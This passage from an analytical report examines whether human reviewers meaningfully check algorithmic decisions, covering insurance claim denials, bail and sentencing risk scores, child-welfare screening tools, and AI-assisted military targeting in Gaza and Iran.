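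There is little evidence yet of what SB 1120 has achieved. The law doesn't require insurers to publish review times or override rates, and the California lawsuit concerns earlier denials. The insurance broker NFP notes that other states have considered similar laws, and that a US Senate committee linked AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays. Such a surge is a reason to inspect the reviews, but it does not show that doctors failed to read the files.

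### Acceptance rates and seconds per case

Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds is much stronger evidence of nominal oversight than the Spanish figure. Nobody can open and read a medical file in that time, so we can conclude that oversight was nominal without knowing which denials were right. The average could include some careful reviews, but not many. If doctors spent a fifth of a second on each of 99% of the claims, they could have spent about 100 seconds on each of the rest, but 297,000 of the 300,000 denials would still have gone unread.

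The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén's scores does not show that the officers' review was nominal, because acceptance after a five-hour interview and acceptance after a hurried one are both recorded as acceptance.

A short review time can show that nobody checked a decision, but not that the decision was wrong. Cigna's list may have been right about most of the claims. The same limit applies to the roughly 20-second checks reported for targets in Gaza, where a mistake does far more harm than wrongly refusing to pay for a blood test.

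A regulator could estimate how many PxDx denials were wrong by having outside doctors read the full files for 400 chosen at random, which would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. If the doctors disagreed with 40, the true share of wrong denials would probably lie between 7% and 13%, or about 21,000 to 39,000 of the 300,000. Spain could have specialists assess a sample of VioGén cases without seeing the scores, then compare their ratings with the risk levels officers accepted. The specialists would sometimes be wrong too, so their ratings would be a weaker standard than a completed medical file.

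## American judges who override risk scores

American bail judges override their algorithms far more often than Spanish police override VioGén, but most don't seem to improve on the algorithms' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city where judges rejected more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain someone. They estimate that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

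After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they can't pay the required deposit.

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. It is usually based on age, criminal record and the current charge. A 20% chance of a missed court date doesn't settle whether a person should be in jail, so many courts set a cut-off that turns the score into a recommendation, and show the judge both.

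### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky judges could already see risk scores before a June 2011 law required them to consider the scores. The law also recommended against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article.

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened after the change. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

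According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge released 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation for the other 63%.

Judges had the scores before 2011, so the law makes it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below the high-risk cut-off, which now came with a lenient recommendation, with cases just above it, which did not. Near the cut-off, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright attributes this to a change in who would be blamed. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. The results fit this explanation, though court records can't show what judges were thinking.

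Fear of blame can also make judges defer to risk scores. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct by released defendants barely changed, so the added deference under public scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

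An earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024), also compared Black and white defendants with identical scores. The lenient recommendation helped the Black defendants less, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it. A racial gap can therefore grow even if no individual judge treats the two groups differently.

In a hypothetical example, two counties each have 1,000 eligible defendants, all either Black or white. In the first, 100 are Black, and the judge's rate of lenient decisions rises by 20 percentage points for both groups. In the second, 500 are Black, and the rate rises by 5 points for both groups. Across the two counties, the rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants. A court that checked each judge separately for bias would find none. Albright's result doesn't rule out additional bias by individual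 judges. The 2025 version of the paper has no section on race.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Courts across Virginia have used risk scores at sentencing, the stage at issue in *Loomis*, since 2002. The scores predict whether a person convicted of a felony will offend again, and are used to recommend some low-risk people for an alternative to prison. The median judge grants the alternative to only about 40% of those recommended, according to the American Constitution Society.

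*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the scores changed judges' sentencing decisions. According to an earlier version of the paper, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But the study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, which the state had wanted to reduce. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

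Part of the reason is that judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, according to the summary of the study in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). A 19-year-old may be more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old with the same record, but many people would still consider the 19-year-old less to blame. A judge can shorten the sentence for that reason and still agree with the prediction. If the 19-year-old then reoffends, the override will look like a mistake in any study that counts only new crimes.

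Some departures from the scores are harder to justify. In the abstract for Harvard's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

### Judging overrides when half the outcomes are missing

Bail decisions are a better test of reviewers' predictions because the law gives judges fewer aims. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges are supposed to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. They may consider a defendant's circumstances only as evidence of the risk of either.

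The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and the recommendation, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, a detailed description of the charges, and warnings from court staff.

Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, judges were harsher than it recommended in roughly 100 of every 1,000 cases and more lenient in roughly 86.

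To find out whether such overrides help, one has to deal with two problems. The first is that judges differ in how many people they are willing to release. A lenient judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest will still override some recommendations to detain, and this shows a difference in policy, not in skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they ask what would have happened had the court released the 85% with the lowest scores. The measure is

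judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where "misconduct" means missing court or being arrested again, and the rate is a share of the people released. A positive result means that the judge picked worse than the algorithm.

The second problem is that some people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) describes the same lack of data as a difficulty for automated bail systems.

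Angelova and colleagues use the way the court assigns cases to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm decided whom to release. Judges work in shifts, and within a given shift and time period the court assigns defendants almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix. Some judges release nearly everyone below a certain risk score, and their results approximate what would happen if the court released that whole group. The researchers plot each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate of those released, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at 100% release. They repeat this at different cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each release rate.

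| Who goes free | Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | Just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

The last row is surprising because the people the judges released had a higher misconduct rate than the estimate for all defendants, which suggests that the judges were jailing people who were safer than average. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, because more people would have been free. About 147 per 1,000 defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, compared with about 132 under the judges. The extra 15 would have come from 170 additional releases, a rate of only 9%. That rate is very uncertain, and the true figure for the jailed group could be around 20%.

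Across all cases, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% of all judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

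The estimate that 90% of judges did worse depends heavily on the line drawn through the points. Without that line, the jailed defendants might all have behaved or all have misbehaved, and the share of judges who did worse could be anything from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge, still puts the share at 87% or more. I trust the finding that most judges did worse more than the claim that a tenth did better, because the 90% has a standard error of about 6 points. The group that did better could be anywhere from almost nobody to about a fifth of the judges.

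### What the better judges did differently

Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences between them were not just luck. But a court could not easily use this to decide which judges may override risk scores, because even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well each judge performed.

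The researchers instead compared two groups. They classed judges as "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and all others as "high-skill". This definition is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse counts as high-skill. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

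The better judges did not override less often, and they were not more experienced. They also did not differ significantly in gender, race or party. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group, but of the several personal characteristics tested, only this one had a significant effect, and it could be a coincidence.

Both groups also treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in much the same way. They differed in what they did with everything else:

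- Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much.
- They were readier to release people charged with violence against an adult, or about whom court staff had added a warning. Both of these did predict misconduct.
- After a hearing in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate hardly moved.
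- In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

High-skill judges also relied less on money bail and more on supervision, drug treatment and orders to stay away from a victim. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as better use of information. Another possible explanation is that supervision and treatment changed how the defendants behaved. If so, some of these judges' advantage came from having more useful options than "release" and "detain", and training others to predict better would not reproduce that part.

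### The trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides stronger evidence of what happens when judges see a risk score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners, who run the first hearing after an arrest, received the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. It came with a recommendation to require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a release for which the defendant pays nothing.

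The commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. When the score for new crime was 5 out of 6, they granted a signature bond in 45% of cases if they could see the assessment and 58% if they couldn't. But the share of defendants accused of a new crime before their cases ended was 28% where commissioners could see the assessment and 27% where they couldn't, a difference that chance can explain. The researchers also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

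*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from the same trial. Its counts show how misleading an agreement rate can be.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Decision was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Decision was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
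| Cash bail imposed | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the algorithm's recommendation changed how often the commissioners agreed with it by less than 6 points. They agreed three times in four when they saw it, but they would have reached the same answer in about 70% of cases without it. The right-hand column alone might therefore make the algorithm seem more influential than it was. Few agencies can make this comparison, because few hide the algorithm's output from a random half of their reviewers.

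The random split also makes it possible to compare errors despite the missing outcomes. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 cases in each half, the commissioners grant 750 signature bonds with the recommendation, and 150 of the people released offend. Without it, they grant 760, and 160 offend. In both halves, 600 people go free and behave well. Nobody can count the people who had to post cash bail but would have behaved well without it, so the total number of errors in each half is unknown.

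But the two halves are alike on average, so about the same number of people in each, *U*, would behave well if everyone got a signature bond. The errors are 150 + (*U* − 600) with the recommendation and 160 + (*U* − 600) without it, a difference of 10 whatever *U* is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this approach to the real data and found that the recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. They also estimated that the score alone would have done worse than the commissioners, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended. They estimated that a large language model they tried in 2024 would also have done worse than the commissioners.

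This seems to contradict the result from the other city, where the algorithm beat most judges. One likely reason is that the scores differed in quality. The other city had developed its own score and updated it using data on local defendants. In Dane County, defendants rated as high risk for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those rated as low risk. Griffin and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the trial found no benefit. They also estimate that the type of bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even an excellent score could improve little.

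The studies also define a mistake differently. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the commissioners imposed it in a quarter. Ben-Michael and colleagues count that extra severity against the algorithm, whereas Angelova and colleagues remove differences in severity by comparing at equal release rates. An algorithm that ranks defendants well but has its cut-off set too low could therefore do well by the second method despite doing badly by the first. The trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had already suggested that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county puts great weight on preventing missed hearings and new crimes.

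Small effects like these appear typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Worse predictions and worse decisions

A judge who predicts risk poorly may still make a good decision by overriding a score, if the override serves a purpose the score leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual judgment is especially desirable when the algorithm lacks highly relevant information, including morally relevant information. A plausible example is a defendant who is the only carer for a small child, because jailing that person does more harm than jailing someone with the same score and no dependants.

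Angelova and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the analysis for missed court dates alone, new arrests alone, and arrests for violent crimes alone, and the results were similar. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

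None of these checks covers the carer. Family status was not one of the groups, and the weighting includes harm done by people who are released but not harm done to people who are jailed. A new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime, because it depends partly on where police look. The city's law would not let a judge release the carer out of sympathy, so such an override might be unlawful, but it would not necessarily be wrong.

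Still, I doubt that hidden good purposes explain most of the overrides. After someone unconnected to their cases was arrested for a violent crime, judges jailed more people for a few shifts, and release rates for non-white defendants fell by 10 points. It is hard to think of a good purpose that would explain this. Leniency towards young people in Virginia is different, because it follows a principle that a judge could state openly and a legislature could accept or reject.

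The two kinds of override would be easier to separate if judges had to record, before the outcome was known, whether they disagreed with the prediction or accepted it but had another reason to depart from the recommendation. Researchers could then compare overrides of the first kind with what defendants did. For the second kind, someone would have to judge whether the reason was good, because misconduct rates don't measure that.

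## Child-welfare staff who corrected a faulty score

Bail judges mostly did harm when they overrode risk scores, but child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When a technical fault gave some families the wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. This is good evidence that officials can catch an algorithm's errors in real work, although these errors were unusually easy for them to catch.

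### How call screeners use the score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to Allegheny County's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The screener knows what the caller said and can look up hundreds of facts about the family, such as earlier reports and criminal records. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed such records into a score from 1 to 20.

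Two statistical models estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely the child is to be reported again. The tool ranks each estimate from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score of any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", although the screener can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

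The office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to Allegheny County (2024). Investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude about the family.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

The fault made the county's database return zeros for some facts, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. For *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They left out cases the law required the county to investigate.

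Their test compares families with similar displayed scores. Suppose two families both show a 13, but one should have had an 18. A screener who simply follows the score will treat them alike. A screener who reads the records and listens to the call may notice that the second family is in more danger. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the results were:

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services |
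|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because investigators who had not seen the score found that most of these families needed services (right-hand column).

Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation because of what the caller said, but others probably received an unnecessary one.

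Screeners who ignored the scores would also have investigated the riskier families more often, but screeners' decisions changed once they had the tool. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label. Oddly, the rate was about the same for families in this group whose displayed score was far too low. Perhaps having the tool made screeners pay more attention to family history in general.

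The method may also make the screeners look more skilful than they were. A family's records can change after the report, for example if the county identifies a different person as the abuser. An investigation that uncovered such information could have raised the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

A more important limit is that screeners could still look up the facts the tool missed because of the fault, and use them to correct the score. The study doesn't show that they could recognise a bad prediction when the tool had all the right facts. Green doubts that people can do this harder task.

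### Fewer injuries without more investigations

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar score, covering 4,681 children in a large, unnamed Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. They could see the score only for a randomly chosen group of households.

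Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but did not require it. The teams' notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The trial's original plan, recorded in the AEA RCT Registry for economics experiments, was to require teams to check the score, so staff may have felt less free to skip it than the word "voluntary" suggests.

The researchers used hospital records to find out what happened to the children afterwards. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

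| Hospital visits | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 11% |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 34% |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 0.079 | −44% | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 14% |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 59% |

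All six measures fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. An index that combines them narrowly is (p = 0.046), but the researchers specified only the separate outcomes, not the index, before they analysed the hospital records. In an earlier version of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated a 29% fall in injuries, using only children reported in the trial's first year. The evidence that the score protected children is therefore encouraging but not strong. One other result supports it. When the score was temporarily unavailable for some households that should have had it, their children did no better than those in the comparison group.

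When the teams had the score, they seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or a larger share of the high-scoring ones. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits of these kinds afterwards.

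One possible explanation is that a surprising score made the teams look more closely at other information. The score summarised a family's history but did not include the new allegation. If a school reports that a child keeps arriving hungry, and the score is 18, the team learns that the family probably has a long record. It can then ask what has changed, which may matter more than the score. Perhaps a parent has started drinking again, or the child has moved in with someone new.

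The teams' notes give this explanation some support. When the score was available, the teams mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and used words about time or urgency, such as "new" and "prior", 4.3 points more often. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the notes don't record why the teams raised these subjects, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding people of the family's history.

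The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. The researchers instead estimated how such a group would have fared, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under plausible assumptions about how much an investigation helps, teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that they did better than the algorithm would have alone.

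*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, describes another trial, which covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reviewers can therefore sometimes improve decisions by following a score, as well as by looking beyond it.

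### How teams explained surprising scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied what such teams say to each other, using transcripts of 207 cases in Douglas County, Colorado. In some of the cases, the team could see a score. The county introduced the tool in February 2019 through a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each case.

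Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but had little use for those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score agreed with their view, they accepted it and moved on. When it didn't, they usually kept their decision and gave one of three kinds of reason:

- **Too much weight on the past.** A team closed a case with a score of 19 because the county had already investigated the old concerns behind it.
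- **Too much weight on one risk.** Workers thought a parent's drinking had inflated a score, although the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks.
- **Missing context.** Workers said a score reflected allegations against a biological parent, but the child was now staying with a step-parent.

These are sensible reasons for departing from a score, and an officer who sees only a finished number could not give them. But some workers misunderstood the tool and expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although it did not use criminal records. They never questioned a score that agreed with them, which looks like selective adherence. The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so we can't tell from them whether the teams were right.

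Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to look again at unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed the new concerns to colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the child. In both cases staff were surprised by the score and went back to the evidence, as the explanation for the Colorado trial would predict, but most surprises in Douglas County did not lead staff to do this.

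The timing of the score may explain part of the difference. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach an initial view before they looked at the score. In the other Colorado county, teams looked at it after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated. Deciding first could have led the Douglas County teams to defend their initial view, as may have happened with the physicians who used GPT-4. Neither county's study compared the two orders.

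### Pressure to agree and racial disparity

A screener in Allegheny County needs a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case but not to investigate it. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reanalysed the fault and found a slight automation bias in these cases, although screeners still overrode the tool appropriately most of the time. In Douglas County, one team that had decided to close a case worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score".

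Fear of blame can create such pressure without a formal rule, as it seems to have done for bail judges. If a screener closes a high-scoring case and the child dies, the score will be in the file. An unnecessary investigation is less likely to make the news, but it can frighten and stigmatise a family. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, cite critics who fear that these tools will displace workers' judgment, and other research suggesting that workers sometimes deliberately soften the tools' effects.

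Critics also worry that the scores may be biased against Black families and poor families. The models are trained on child-welfare agencies' past decisions, so if an agency was too quick to remove Black children, the scores can repeat that mistake. The models also have more records on families who have used public services. A screener cannot detect either problem by checking one family's file for errors.

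The evidence so far does not show that the scores worsened racial disparities in these offices. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, the county investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children. The later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no significant change in disparities, but estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced much larger ones. Baron and colleagues found no sign of wider racial gaps in Northampton County either.

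When teams in the Colorado trial did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The gap largely disappeared when they saw it. This is the trial's most striking result on race, but also one of its least certain, because the trial included only 170 Black children and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Gaps in hospital visits by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper had reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how their software handled the test.

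Results elsewhere are mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a study of 121 American counties. The study found smaller racial gaps where agencies used such tools, but possibly more intervention in poor families and no clear fall in later maltreatment assessments.

### Conditions under which review worked

The Allegheny and Colorado offices gave their staff several things that the Cigna doctors and many Spanish police officers lacked.

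| Condition | Allegheny County | Colorado trial |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The call and the original records | The new allegation, family history and criminal records |
| Time | Enough to look up records during screening | Usually less than 15 minutes per case |
| Authority | Screener decides, but needs approval to close a "mandatory" case | Team decides |
| Discussion | With a supervisor in some cases | In a team that had to agree |
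| No duty to follow the score | Staff could depart from any score | The tool gave a score but no recommendation |

De-Arteaga and colleagues add that Allegheny's screeners had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. They also suspect that the lack of explanations for the tool's scores may have helped. An explanation could have exposed the fault, but it could also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original records.

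Independent information is probably the most important of these conditions, because without it the Allegheny screeners could not have known that a family's history was missing. But no study changed one condition at a time, so this ranking is a judgment. Even the evidence on teams is weak. The Colorado trial could not show whether larger teams prevented more harm than smaller ones, and no one in it decided alone.

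The conditions also don't guarantee a large benefit. In another western American county, teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limit. Haim and Vaithianathan compared the morning and afternoon meetings across about 130,000 observations. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families, though this effect faded over time. Their decisions about higher-risk families did not change. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado trial's tool, so hostility to such scores is unlikely to explain the modest result.

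Experience may be the hardest condition to preserve. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, since the score is often informative. But as senior staff leave, the next faulty score may go to workers who have never judged a family without one. An office could give new workers practice judging without the score by hiding it in a random share of cases, as Dane County did with its bail assessments.

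## Human approval of AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. The software suggested or ranked targets in Gaza and Iran, and officers formally approved the attacks. Their task resembled that of Allegheny County's call screeners, but an officer's mistake could result in a bombing that killed the wrong people.

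A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover either system. Under the UN expert group's draft definition, a system does not count as an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each target, even if the approval takes a second. The word "solely" created a similar gap in European data law. An army could take a banned weapon, add an officer who confirms every target it picks, and call the result decision support. A treaty could require the approval to be meaningful, but someone would then have to judge how well officers review secret targets.

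Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that states can ban or restrict a physical weapon, but a judgment made within a process is much harder to regulate. The bombs dropped on targets Lavender suggested, for example, were ordinary ones that no treaty on autonomous weapons would ban.

### What officers said about Lavender

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from testimony. Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. +972 Magazine (2024) identified each officer only by an initial.

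According to the officers, Lavender marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army relied on it almost completely. Commanders gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why it had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

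One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". In the passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That is far longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, but checking a target's sex can only catch women whom the system marked by mistake. Suppose a list of 1,000 people includes 100 who are not militants, ten of them women. A perfect check would remove the ten women and leave the other 90 wrong targets, however long officers spent on it.

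The officers also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives the same figure as an upper limit. If that rate held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. Nobody outside the army can check how it counted errors, or how many of the 37,000 it attacked. The 10% is the error rate of the software alone, and no one has published the share of its errors that officers caught.

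The Conversation describes a companion system called Where's Daddy?, which reportedly tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. If the 20-second check missed a wrong name, the military could therefore attack a home with that person's relatives inside.

The Israeli military denied much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

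The army's denial and the officers' testimony conflict over what Lavender is for, but their accounts of the checks could both be true, because officers may have skipped the independent examination that the rules require. Both sides accept that the system exists and that people formally made the decisions. The officers were describing poor work by themselves and their colleagues, which makes them more believable, but six anonymous people can't speak for the whole army. Logs showing which files officers opened, and for how long, would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

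If the officers are right, the army probably had the capacity for a better review. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take nearly 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 analysts working eight hours every day. Ten minutes might not be enough to establish whether someone is a militant, but an analyst could look at the intelligence behind the name.

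### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven, built by the software company Palantir and running Anthropic's language model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets, according to Summers. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates in those 24 hours.

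The attack began within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) describes how Anthropic had refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. Although the dispute was partly about autonomous weapons, Anthropic's model Claude was still used in a system in which people approved the targets.

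These press reports all describe AI as having a large part in target selection, but they don't establish how people reviewed its work. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't measure the time spent on each target, because many officers can work at once and prepare targets beforehand. The military hasn't published how long approvals took or how often officers rejected a suggestion. It is also unclear how many targets Maven proposed and how many it only ranked or processed after people had listed them.

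### The school at Minab

About an hour into the campaign, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded, though other counts differ somewhat. The school stood beside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. According to NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026), the missiles probably hit the school as part of a precision strike on the compound, possibly because the targeting information was out of date.

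The US government has been slow to accept even this. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us".

The Pentagon had still not released its investigation in late September, so the public knows its findings only from officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, summarises what Bloomberg learned from such officials. The headline claims more than the text, in which AI is only part of the explanation:

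- **Old intelligence.** American databases listed the whole compound as a military site. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.
- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.
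- **Reliance on Maven.** Staff used it to do in minutes what had once taken hours. Some reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag the school.

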